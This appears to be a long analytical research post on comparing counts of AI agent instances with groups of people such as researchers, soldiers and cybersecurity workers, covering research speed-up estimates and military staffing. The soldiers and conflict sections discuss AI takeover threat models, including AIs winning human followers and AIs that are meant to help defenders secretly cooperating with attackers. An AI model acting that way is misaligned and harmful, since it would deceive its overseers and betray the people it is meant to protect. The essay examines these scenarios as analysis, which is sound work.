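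The other exponent, β (beta), describes how ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A one-off increase in AI researchers would therefore produce a burst of progress that slows down, unless their number or ability keeps growing.

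The equation allows a rough test against Anthropic's 30,000 agents. The table treats all 3,500 employees as researchers, adds the agents to them and sets λ at 0.5.

| Assumption about the agents | Labour compared with staff alone | Predicted speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Each does one employee's work | 9.6 times | 3.1 times |
| All work nonstop at human speed | 38.5 times | 6.2 times |
| The same, but 80% of the time is waiting | 8.5 times | 2.9 times |

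If AI caused 80% of a doubling, as METR guesses, it produced a speed-up of about 1.8 times. All three predictions are too high. The exponent may be lower than 0.5, the average agent may do less than a researcher, or something other than labour may be limiting progress. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are evidence against dividing 30,000 by 3,500 and expecting research to go nine times as fast.

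### Chips for experiments

AI research needs experiments, which use the same chips as the agents. Dean forecasts that the share of the leading company's computing power used for experiments will rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share used for running AI researchers will rise from 1% in early 2025 to only about 6% in 2027. Dean doesn't expect the second share to go higher, because the company would already have plenty of research labour, and more agents would leave fewer chips for testing their ideas. So the million copies are roughly the number Dean thinks would be useful, and the hardware could run many more.

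Other parts of the job can hold research back too. Kwa, who works at METR, has modelled how much researchers gain from faster coding when the rest of their work takes as long as before. If coding takes half of an engineer's week and the other half can't go faster, even instant coding can only double the engineer's output.

Estimates of the overall effect differ widely. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that AI progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough to double it.

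These estimates can be written in the same form as the growth equation, with progress rising as a power of the speed of labour. Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of 0.19 and the Redwood guess implies 0.43, so a fourfold increase in the speed of labour would make progress 1.3 or 1.8 times as fast, respectively. METR's later figures fit the Redwood guess better, though the models had improved by then and staff may have been more than four times as productive.

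Mowshowitz reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is reassuring for the forecasters, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A constraint that doesn't appear at twice the old pace could also still appear at ten times that pace.

### A small number of people

Research output is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 scientists who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. Papers are a poor measure of progress, but the inequality is probably at least as large for important discoveries.

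If the top 1% of researchers produce most of the progress, AI should be compared with about 110,000 people rather than 11 million, and an instance must match their ability. A million instances of average ability could run many experiments without having the key idea. The best people also choose what everyone else works on, so averaging ability across a lab understates their contribution.

Hiring at Anthropic suggests that this kind of ability is becoming more valuable. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers there increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. The company has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff.

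However, an AI developer can run its best model on every chip it has, whereas a university can't copy its best physicist. The value of AI labour therefore depends heavily on how good the best model is. If that model became as good as the top 1% of researchers, every instance of it would be too, and the inequality among human researchers would make AI labour more valuable.

### Speed instead of numbers

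Duplication is a problem for researchers who work in parallel. A single researcher who thinks faster doesn't have it, because each step can build on the result of the last. In the growth equation, this means that λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed. With λ at 0.5, the same total amount of labour can have very different effects:

- 49 researchers at normal speed make progress 7 times as fast as one.
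- 7 researchers at 7 times normal speed make progress 18.5 times as fast.
- One researcher at 49 times normal speed makes progress 49 times as fast.

Within limits, AI companies can choose between running more copies and running faster ones. Dean gives an example with 1,000 of the specialised chips that a leading company might have in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The second option produces only a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because the chips spend more of their capacity on moving data. But with λ at 0.5, it would produce about 1.4 times as much progress. Running more copies is better only if λ is above 0.56.

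A company concerned about duplication may therefore prefer fewer, faster instances, and its concurrent count will fall as its research capacity rises. Dean expects some shift this way in 2028, as extra copies become less useful.

Faster AI workers still have to wait for slow experiments, so the three results above hold only if the experiments also speed up or the work needs none, as in much of mathematics.

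### Skill at choosing experiments

If experiments are the bottleneck, the most useful researcher is the one who needs the fewest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability, called experimental taste. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as preparing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The coding agent was the same in every attempt, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

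Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave them the same coding agent and budget, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so a result that took the best expert 40 hours of chip time would take the model about 17. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

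This is a good reply to the argument about scarce chips, since a lab whose researchers need less than half the chip time per result has in effect more than doubled its hardware. It is also some evidence about the top of the distribution, because the standard was the best of at least two specialists on each task, not an average researcher. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

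The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have improved more at reaching good results quickly than at reaching better ones. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just noise, whereas the strongest experts did so from the start.

TasteVal doesn't settle whether models can have the rare, important ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. People had also chosen the problems and supplied a quick, reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop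 could be chance.

Real research seldom has a score, which may help explain why models did worse at designing experiments when Epoch AI tested them on its own work.

Choosing a problem is harder to test, because experts disagree about which problems are worth working on. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original tests, did so 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

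TasteVal also provides no direct evidence about duplication, since each model ran one experiment at a time. A model that is 2.3 times as efficient reaches the same result in less time on the same chip, but that doesn't show that 10,000 copies could divide up a research programme without repeating each other's work.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two existing forecasting models. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improvements in research taste alone would keep accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these extrapolations naive because the calculations assume that skill at small experiments on one chip improves at the same rate as skill at frontier research.

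In the second model, by economists, AI progress sustains itself under most assumptions if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of the budget. In this model, the share of research that still needs people matters more than the number of agents a lab can run.

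## Comparison with soldiers

Scientists and engineers are the right people to count when a claim is about inventions, but writers making claims about conflict compare AIs with soldiers. In his essay on Cold Takes, for example, Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat the combined forces of the whole world, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. Readers who picture that conflict will want to know how big each army is, and the essay's ratio of more than 100 AI copies for each member of the US forces seems to tell them.

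It is a weaker answer than it looks, because most soldiers don't fight and the larger army often loses.

### How many soldiers there are

The usual source for counts of soldiers is *The Military Balance*, a yearbook from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The World Bank publishes a series based on it that runs to 2020. Our World in Data explains that the series includes everyone on full-time duty, including conscripts, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped well enough to support or replace regular troops. It excludes reservists unless they are on a long-term assignment. By this definition, the world has roughly 27 million soldiers, or one for every 300 people.

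The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty and about 800,000 in the reserves. Karnofsky's 317 million copies come to about 240 for each active-duty member of the US forces, 150 if the reserves are included, and 12 for each soldier in the world. The last ratio is by far the smallest, but it fits his essay best because the essay is about AIs against all of humanity.

Counting paramilitary forces can change the ranking of the largest armies. WorldAtlas' *The Largest Armies In The World* ranks China first, with 2,035,000 active troops, and lists another 510,000 reservists and 500,000 paramilitaries, who together would increase that number by about half. But IndexMundi's *Armed forces personnel, total*, an older copy of the World Bank series, includes paramilitaries and ranks India first, with 3,045,000.

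Armies can also grow quickly. Ukraine had about 200,000 active troops before the 2022 invasion and now has around 730,000. Peacetime troop numbers are therefore a poor guide to how many people a country could call on in a long war.

Headcounts ignore equipment too. Tempo's *10 Largest Armies in the World by Active Personnel in 2026* lists 1.3 million active troops for North Korea. The United States has the same number, so an AI count would produce the same ratio against either country, even though the two forces are not equally strong. Governments worldwide spent $2.72 trillion on defence in 2024, about $100,000 for each of the 27 million soldiers. Part of that money buys vehicles, fuel and ammunition, and an AI instance comes with none of these.

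### What soldiers do all day

Military writers call the number of combat troops relative to everyone else the *tooth-to-tail ratio*. *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath 2007), a historical study for the US Army, sorts the troops in the Army's overseas deployments from 1917 to 2005 by main function. The shares below are for deployed forces since 1941. The averages are roughly the midpoints of the ranges, scaled to add up to 100%. The last column is a rough judgement about software and does not come from McGrath.

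| Function | Average share | Range | Examples | What software could do without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 32.5% | 25–39% | infantry, tanks, artillery | very little |
| Logistics | 34% | 32–43% | supply, transport, repairs, hospitals | ordering, scheduling, records |
| Headquarters | 24.5% | 16–38% | command, planning, administration | most of it |
| Life support | 9% | 6–14% | running bases, communications networks, finance, legal advice | the office work |

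Two-thirds of a deployed army is tail, meaning support rather than combat, but much of the tail's work is physical. Army surgeons and mechanics who change tank engines both count as logistics, for example. If software could do 80% of the work in headquarters, 40% in life support, 20% in logistics and none in combat, it could do 30% of the army's work. These percentages are guesses, but the total is unlikely to be close to two-thirds.

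If the same 30% held for all the world's forces, it would amount to the work of about 8 million soldiers. Karnofsky's copies would outnumber them 40 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 for all soldiers. The 40 to 1 ratio supports a narrower claim because it compares the AIs with planners, clerks and supply officers and leaves out everyone who fights.

More planners may not make an army much stronger, either. In 1776, an American infantry regiment of 733 had a headquarters of 13. By 1974, headquarters made up 38% of the US Army's force in Germany. McGrath notes that headquarters grew as communications improved, although one might have expected them to shrink. In 1974, Congress required the Army to keep a larger share of combat troops. Adding thousands of AI planners to such a force might mainly produce more plans. Intelligence analysis is probably an exception, because armies collect far more images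 and recordings than their analysts can examine.

A count of soldiers also misses civilians who do the same work. In January 2005, contractors made up 31% of the Army's force in Iraq, mostly in logistics and life support. They cooked, drove and maintained bases, work that soldiers had done in earlier wars. If an army hired AI instances to do its paperwork, they would probably also appear in its accounts as a purchased service, and the official number of troops might not change.

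### Holding ground

According to the Heritage Foundation's *An Overview of Land Warfare*, only land forces can take and hold ground and control the people who live there. Doing this takes a lot of people. In an earlier study of occupations, counterinsurgencies, peacekeeping operations and police forces, McGrath concluded that a force needs at least 13.26 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, including 4.1 on police duties.

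For a country of 50 million people, that means 663,000 troops. For the whole world it would mean 110 million, four times as many soldiers as there are. Karnofsky's copies outnumber that force nearly three to one, but without machines they couldn't staff a checkpoint. McGrath's rule is based on human troops among human populations, so we can't use it to estimate how many robots would be needed. It does show how much of the work of "forcibly containing" people can't be done by software.

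As armies buy more drones and other uncrewed vehicles, software will be able to do more of the combat work. The number of vehicles will limit how much it can do, because a thousand instances can't drive one truck any faster than one can. The number of instances will therefore still be the wrong thing to count.

### Military cyber forces

Having a body hardly matters for soldiers who carry out operations on computer networks. US Cyber Command, which runs these operations, declared its Cyber Mission Force fully operational in 2018, with 133 teams and about 6,200 people. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic was running in August 2026 were nearly five times as numerous. If the agents all ran nonstop, they would work as many hours as 20 such forces working 40-hour weeks.

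These agents were doing a software company's work, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. The result also depends heavily on who is counted. Anthropic's agents come to 13% of the US Department of Defense's whole cyber workforce, which the department puts at around 225,000. That figure includes civilians and contractors, many of whom keep ordinary office networks running.

Karnofsky uses a wider group. His appendix considers a case in which AIs greatly outnumber "the humans working on cybersecurity" and the attackers can also coordinate with the AIs that are supposed to be helping the defenders. Most people who work on cybersecurity are civilians, and the professional body ISC2 estimated in 2024 that there were about 5.5 million cybersecurity workers worldwide.

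This is the military comparison that best matches the work. Skill still matters more than numbers, as it does in research, because one person who finds a flaw in a program can be worth more than a hundred who don't.

### A sailor's working week

The 2,000-hour year fits soldiers badly. The US Navy has an official planning figure for the productive hours in a sailor's week, which it uses to decide how many people to put on a ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy divides the hours of work a ship needs each week by that figure. This is the same calculation as converting hours into full-time equivalents, but with a much larger divisor.

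For years the Navy calculated a ship's required crew by dividing its weekly hours of work by 67 hours per sailor. It raised the divisor to 70 during a cost-cutting programme called "optimal manning" and kept it there afterwards, according to Navy Times (2017). For a ship with 21,000 hours of work a week, the change lowers the required crew from 313 to 300.

The 70-hour figure covers only productive work. The Navy planned for 81 hours on duty, but Federal News Network reports that a Navy survey of its crews found 108 hours on duty and 90 of productive work. Each of these figures gives a different round-the-clock factor.

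| Week | Hours | Sailors matched by one nonstop instance |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian full-time week | 40 | 4.2 |
| In port, from a study of two ships | 48 | 3.5 |
| At sea, planned productive work | 70 | 2.4 |
| At sea, planned time on duty | 81 | 2.1 |
| At sea, reported productive work | 90 | 1.9 |
| At sea, reported time on duty | 108 | 1.6 |

The last two rows are doubtful. According to *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017), Richard Spencer, then Secretary of the Navy, said that the survey relied on sailors' own reports and had "very little science to it", and he believed that it counted meals as work. The arithmetic partly supports him. A sailor on duty for 108 hours a week who slept seven and a half hours a night, the minimum the Navy adopted in 2020, would have about an hour a day left for everything else. Either the 108 hours include some meals and rest,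 or the sailors were sleeping much less than seven and a half hours.

The Navy's planned 70-hour week is probably too short. *Navy Force Structure* (2017), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, called it outdated and said it might overstate the time sailors have for productive work. The Navy then restudied its workload and revised the standard in January 2019, so 70 hours is the older figure. With the revised factors, a destroyer needed about 10% more crew, or 32 more people.

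GAO's *Navy Readiness* found that by September 2020 the surface fleet had 15% fewer enlisted sailors than it required. If a crew 15% short did all the work planned for a full crew at 70 hours a week each, every sailor would work about 82 hours a week. That is consistent with the U.S. Naval Institute's statement that most sailors work far longer than the standard, often 80 to 90 hours a week.

A factor of 2.4 is therefore reasonable for sailors at sea, though it slightly favors the AI side. Li and Bye's most capable agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million people working 40 hours a week, but only as many as 80 to 400 million sailors working 70 hours.

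But sailors don't spend the whole year at sea. A sailor who works 70 hours a week during six months at sea and 48 during six months in port averages 59, for a factor of 2.8. American reservists typically serve only one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 310 hours, so in peacetime one instance running nonstop works as many hours as 28 of them. Karnofsky's comparison counts active and reserve personnel together, but no single factor suits both groups.

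Waiting should also be counted differently here. An office agent does nothing useful while it waits for an answer, but a sailor who watches an empty radar screen for four hours has done the job. If an instance, which doesn't get tired, takes over that watch, its quiet hours count in full.

### Does the larger army win?

Even if the roles and hours matched perfectly, the comparison would still depend on the idea that numbers decide wars. The military analyst Stephen Biddle attacked that idea in *Military Power* (2004). He sorted existing explanations of victory into three groups, which The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) lists as greater numbers, better technology and *force employment*, meaning how an army uses what it has. Biddle thought researchers had neglected force employment, and that standard measures of military strength predicted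 the results of wars no better than a coin toss.

One of his examples is the Gulf War of 1991. Before it began, academics, officials and officers forecast American casualties with every method they had. The closest forecast was more than twice the actual number, and most were more than ten times too high. This is good evidence that experts misjudge how many casualties a war will cause, but weaker evidence that they misjudge who will win, since few of them expected Iraq to win.

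Biddle argues that since about 1900, weapons have been so deadly that troops who move in the open die before their numbers can make a difference. Armies that know how to use cover, spread out and coordinate can survive long enough for a numerical advantage to matter. So numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on the skill of both sides. A review of the book, *Military Power* (2005), describes a milder claim, that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology.

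The book is about armies fighting over territory, so it applies to AI only by analogy. But force employment partly involves planning and training, which AI could help with. A few thousand very good AI planners might help a competent army more than millions of mediocre ones, but they would do little for an army whose soldiers couldn't carry out the plans.

More recent measures combine troop numbers with other factors. *The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching text, describes how Carroll and Kenkel (2019) used a machine learning model to predict which side would win a dispute, based on the separate components of a standard index of national power. These components include military personnel, military spending, population and industrial production. It isn't obvious whether such a model should count AI instances as personnel or as a kind of industry, and there has been no war between people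 and AIs from which to learn the answer.

Some military writers think the emphasis on skill and technology has gone too far. In Small Wars Journal, a critic of the US Army's new mobile brigades calls them a "Potemkin force" with too few people to endure real combat, and accuses the Army of ignoring contrary evidence from Ukraine. In a long war an army has to replace its losses, which gives the side with the larger population an advantage. AI instances would have a similar advantage, because an operator can restart a lost instance in moments if the hardware survives. However, thousands of instances may depend on one building's power supply.

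### Cortés and his allies

In writing about AI, the best-known argument that a small force can beat a large one is AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, wrote it to answer people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within about two years had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo argues that the three men's technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, and that the rest of their advantage came from shrewd strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that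 an AI with modest advantages might also succeed even if it started very small.

Matthew Barnett replied that the main cause was disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed a huge share of the people in the Americas. They also killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro encountered. Barnett pointed out that many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs, but their people had immunity to the same diseases, and Europeans failed to conquer much of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

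Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests. His strongest reply is that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires, and he had more support from home, so his case is also a less dramatic precedent. Kokotajlo can also point out that the Aztecs in Mexico still had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors for the final battle. Barnett would answer that an army can lose its commanders while keeping its numbers, and one account of the Aztec army describes roughly this.

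The figures for that battle matter most for the choice of comparison class. About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, and the Aztecs outnumbered them by between 80 and 300 to 1. But Cortés also had 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. With them included, the true ratio was somewhere between almost 4 to 1 against him and 2.5 to 1 in his favour.

Mexico is poor evidence that numbers don't matter, because Cortés won with a very large army made up almost entirely of local allies. The peoples of the region were already hostile to one another and wanted help against the Aztecs, as a reply to Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* explains. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had been thinking about rebelling before Cortés took shelter with them.

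In the talk, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process", in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. He also says that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military. If that is right, a low ratio of AIs to soldiers is weak evidence of safety, because the AIs could start with few instances and gain human followers. A high ratio doesn't prove danger either, because even 317 million copies would have no troops if nobody obeyed them.

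A ratio of AIs to soldiers can support a claim about staff work. An army that ran 30,000 instances nonstop would get as many hours of work as 72,000 people working 70 hours a week. If the US forces had McGrath's average share of headquarters troops, 72,000 people would be a little under a quarter of their headquarters staff. The ratio isn't enough to forecast who would win a war, because it doesn't include the number of people and armed machines that would follow the AIs' orders.

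## One AI count measured against every group

A hundred million AI instances would be nearly four times as many as the world's soldiers but only 3% as many as its workers. That round number is realistic because it falls within the range of 33 million to 171 million agents that Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists for the most capable models. The table assumes that all hundred million instances run continuously.

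| Group | People | 100 million instances, by headcount | By hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people | 3.6 billion | 2.8% | 12% |
| Knowledge workers | 1 billion | 10% | 44% |
| Armed forces | 27 million | 3.7 times | 16 times |
| Researchers | 11 million FTEs | 9 times | 40 times |
| Frontier lab staff | about 10,000 | 10,000 times | 44,000 times |

The last column multiplies by the round-the-clock factor of 4.38, on the usual assumptions that the instances never wait and that everyone in the group works 2,000 hours a year. Employed people average about 44 hours a week, so their figure should be nearer 11% than 12%. If all soldiers worked the 70-hour week that the US Navy plans for at sea, their figure would fall from 16 to 9.

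The date of the human count also matters. UNESCO counted 8.85 million researchers in 2018, and using that number would raise the ratios to 11 and 49. Comparing the AIs of 2027 with the researchers of 2018 therefore overstates the ratios by about a quarter.

The headcount for frontier labs is the least certain. It dates from 2025, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts Anthropic alone at about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. If the labs together now employ 20,000 people, the AIs outnumber them 5,000 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1.

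### What moves the ratio

| What changes | Largest result divided by smallest |
|---|---|
| Group: employed people or frontier lab staff | 360,000 |
| AI count: the two ends of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | 750 |
| Group: employed people or researchers | 330 |
| AI count: 33 million or 171 million | 5.2 |
| Date: one year's growth in capacity | 4.6 |
| Unit: headcount or hours | 4.4 |
| Definition: narrow or broad count of knowledge workers | 2.1 |

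Comparing the same 100 million AI instances with lab staff instead of employed people makes the ratio of AI instances to humans 360,000 times as large. Converting headcount into hours changes that ratio by a factor of only 4.38.

The factor of 360,000 comes from including lab staff, a very small group. Without them, the widest gap is a factor of 330, between employed people and researchers. Some AI counts are more uncertain than that. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's digital workers spans a factor of 750. So the choice of group matters most when a writer compares AIs with a few thousand people.

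Capacity is growing so fast that the year of a count matters about as much as its unit. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 must come from running more agents on the same computing capacity. Even at this pace, a count would take more than eight years to grow 360,000-fold.

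Better data on chips and models could narrow the range of AI counts, but not the gap between 2.8% and 10,000 times, because both ratios are correct. The first measures the AIs against the world economy, and the second measures them against a small industry.

The counting method can also change the result a lot. Epoch AI notes that some earlier forecasters divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day, divided by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain, would run about 116,000 brains, which Epoch rounds to 100,000 workers. Epoch calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million digital workers is only 60 times 116,000. The simulated brains also run all day, while one of Epoch's digital workers does eight hours' work, so 116,000 brains equal about 350,000 digital workers, which reduces the gap to about 20 times.

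### Three groups for seven million digital workers

Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million digital workers with the staff of the world's largest employer, the world's working population and the staff of frontier AI labs. The table repeats those comparisons for the low and high ends of the estimate's interval.

| Group | 400,000 digital workers | 7 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest employer (2.1 million) | 0.2 times | 3.3 times | 143 times |
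| Employed people (3.6 billion) | 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |
| Frontier lab staff (10,000) | 40 times | 700 times | 30,000 times |

Epoch AI describes the working population as two orders of magnitude larger than the 7 million AI workers. With 3.6 billion employed people, it is 510 times as large, which is closer to three orders of magnitude. Epoch concludes that 7 million AI workers would be too few to drive explosive economic growth, even if AI could fully substitute for people. It then considers a scenario in which most of them work on AI research and speed it up substantially, since they far outnumber the world's AI researchers. Both can be true because economic growth depends on everyone's labour, while AI research depends on the labour of very few people.

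The uncertainty in the AI count matters much more for some comparisons than for others. OpenAI might have anywhere from a fifth as many digital workers as the largest employer has staff to 143 times as many, so nobody can be confident which number is bigger. But even the low estimate is 40 times the staff of the frontier labs. The comparison with world employment is also fairly reliable, since even the high estimate would add only 8% to the number of workers, a large but one-off increase.

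The comparison with lab staff has another weakness. Most of the output Epoch AI counted went to ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI couldn't put all 7 million digital workers on research without shutting down its main product.

### All of the AIs and a few of the people

Comparing every AI with a small group of specialists is an easy mistake to make, but the error is obvious when both groups are human. The world's workers outnumber its researchers by about 330 to 1. That ratio doesn't imply that science could go 330 times as fast, because the other workers are doing other jobs, such as growing food and driving buses.

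A short formula makes the assumption visible:

ratio for a group = ratio for all workers × (a ÷ h)

Here *a* is the share of AIs that do the group's work, and *h* is the share of employed people who do it. For 100 million instances, the ratio for all workers is 2.8%. Researchers make up about 0.31% of employed people.

If AIs did the same mix of jobs as people, *a* would equal *h* in every occupation, and AIs in each occupation would be 2.8% as numerous as the people in it, whether researchers, soldiers or any other group. AIs outnumber researchers 9 to 1 only if *a* is 100%, meaning that every instance does research. The ratio of 3.7 for soldiers likewise requires all 100 million instances to do a soldier's work, so the two ratios can't both be true at the same time.

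Suppose that 6% of the instances, or six million, do research. They would be 0.55 times as many as the 11 million human researchers, but would work 2.4 times as many hours. With the 2018 count of researchers, counting only these instances would lower the ratio of AIs to humans from 11 to about 0.7, turning AIs from a large majority into a minority by headcount.

The 6% is Dean's forecast of the share of computing power that one leading company would use to run AI researchers, so applying it to all the world's instances is only an illustration.

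Anthropic's accounts suggest that this is reasonable. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with more than half going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that AI-driven research took about 12% of the R&D computing power in the week of 13–20 July. The 6% in the title is the share for safety work and matches Dean's number only by coincidence. If the bill reflects how Anthropic used its chips that week, AI-driven research took between 6% and 12% of the total. The share used to run the AIs themselves could be lower, because the 12% may include chips the AIs used for experiments.

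Still, there is a good argument for sometimes using the full count. A bus driver needs years of study to become a chemist, but an operator can give an AI instance a new task in seconds. For a claim about what AI could do in an emergency, the right count is the maximum number of instances that operators could reassign.

A single company could run fewer than 100 million instances, because no company owns all the chips. Dean expected each of the two or three largest developers to have 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. With that share of the 100 million, one company could put 15 to 20 million instances on research, or 1.4 to 1.8 for each human researcher in the world. To do this, it would have to stop serving customers and training models, and it would have no chips left for experiments.

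### A rule for choosing the group

One way to find the right group is to imagine adding people instead of AIs. If the world had twice as many researchers, technology would probably advance faster. If it had twice as many cashiers, it probably wouldn't, so cashiers don't belong in a comparison about technical progress. The rest of the rule follows from treating the AIs as the extra people:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
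2. Name the human activity that decides whether it comes true.
3. Take the people who do that activity.
4. Match the units, including the place and the year.
5. Count only the AIs that do that activity.

Writers often overlook geography when they choose a comparison group. Li and Bye's count is for the whole world, but they compare it with the US population, 342 million, and the number of US knowledge workers, 100 million. A hundred million instances would equal the number of American knowledge workers but only a tenth of the number worldwide. Most of the chips may well end up in the United States, since Dean expected it to have about five-sixths of the world's AI power use by the end of 2027. But the agents will have customers abroad, so people in countries such as Germany and India would otherwise do much of their work.

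Epoch AI's 2025 comparison has the opposite mismatch because it compares the AIs of one company, OpenAI, with all the world's workers. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, so a count for the whole industry would have been several times as large.

The fifth step should also exclude AIs that can't do the activity to an acceptable standard. Hong and colleagues mention that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job. The AI failed every task, so the right AI count for that job was zero, however many instances the chips could run.

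### Growth

Someone might claim that 100 million instances would raise world output by a tenth. Paid work of every kind contributes to output, so the comparison group is all 3.6 billion employed people. Together they work as many hours as 4 billion people with 40-hour weeks. Running nonstop, the instances would work as many hours as 420 million people with 40-hour weeks, or 10.5% of the human total.

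That would raise output by only about 6%, assuming no extra equipment and the illustrative exponent of 0.6 on labour. If only a third of the instances worked for customers, roughly the share at Anthropic, the gain would be about 2%.

On these assumptions the claim is false. The result isn't conclusive, though, because an hour of work is worth far more in some jobs than in others. According to UN News (2026), nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day. AI instances that did the work of accountants and engineers would add a larger share of output than of hours worked.

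The result could also change quickly. Epoch AI explains that the case for explosive growth rests on companies being able to double the number of AI chips in a year, which nobody can do with the number of people. If the count kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the instances would match all human working hours in about 18 months. UN News reports that jobs are projected to grow 3.1% this year in low-income countries, where job growth is fastest. But the instances would run out of work they could do without bodies long before they matched human hours.

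*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that economic transformation depends on agents' skills and on thresholds in how well they coordinate. If this is right, 100 million agents that work separately could change the economy much less than 100 million that can run a company together. The ratio to human workers would be 2.8% in both cases, so a growth forecast also needs information about coordination.

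### Research

The claim that AI is speeding up research at one lab is easier to test because some results are available. The activity is AI research, and the human comparison group is the lab's own staff. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents in August 2026 covers its main internal platforms, so it already excludes the instances that serve customers.

There were between five and six agents for each of the 5,300 employees in late September. Quiroz-Gutierrez gave a figure of 3,500 employees, which implies between eight and nine agents each, but that figure was probably out of date by then. If each agent did as much as one employee, the agents and staff together would supply 6.7 times as much labour as the staff alone.

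The rule picks a suitable group, but reading 6.7 as the speed-up would overstate it by a factor of more than three, because METR found a speed-up of only about two times.

The doubling fits some forecasts. Redwood Research guesses that speeding up staff fivefold would double progress, and it thinks that under the AI Futures Project's model this would take roughly an eightfold speed-up. A 6.7-fold increase in labour falls between the two.

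The agreement is probably partly luck. Both conversions are for people who work faster, and adding agents that work in parallel should help less than speeding people up. Many of the agents and employees also weren't doing research, and METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The comparison is therefore only a weak test of either conversion.

### Conflict

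The rule gives no usable ratio for the claim that AIs could defeat all of humanity, because nobody knows whether fighting, cyberattacks, making weapons or persuading people to change sides would matter most in such a war. Soldiers are the obvious group to compare, but only AI instances that controlled armed machines could replace combat troops, so the 3.7 to 1 ratio of 100 million instances to soldiers isn't useful.

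A narrower claim works better. Suppose somebody argues that AI attackers could overwhelm the people who defend the world's computer networks. Cybersecurity work would decide the outcome, and about 5.5 million people did that work in 2024. All 100 million AI instances would outnumber them 18 to 1. If 6% of the instances joined the attack, the ratio would be about 1.1 to 1, or 4.8 to 1 in hours worked.

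The defenders would have AIs too. If another 6% of the instances worked for them, there would be 6 million attackers against 11.5 million defenders, counting both people and AIs. If those AIs were secretly cooperating with the attackers, as Karnofsky fears, they would count as attackers instead.

### Claims that depend on several groups

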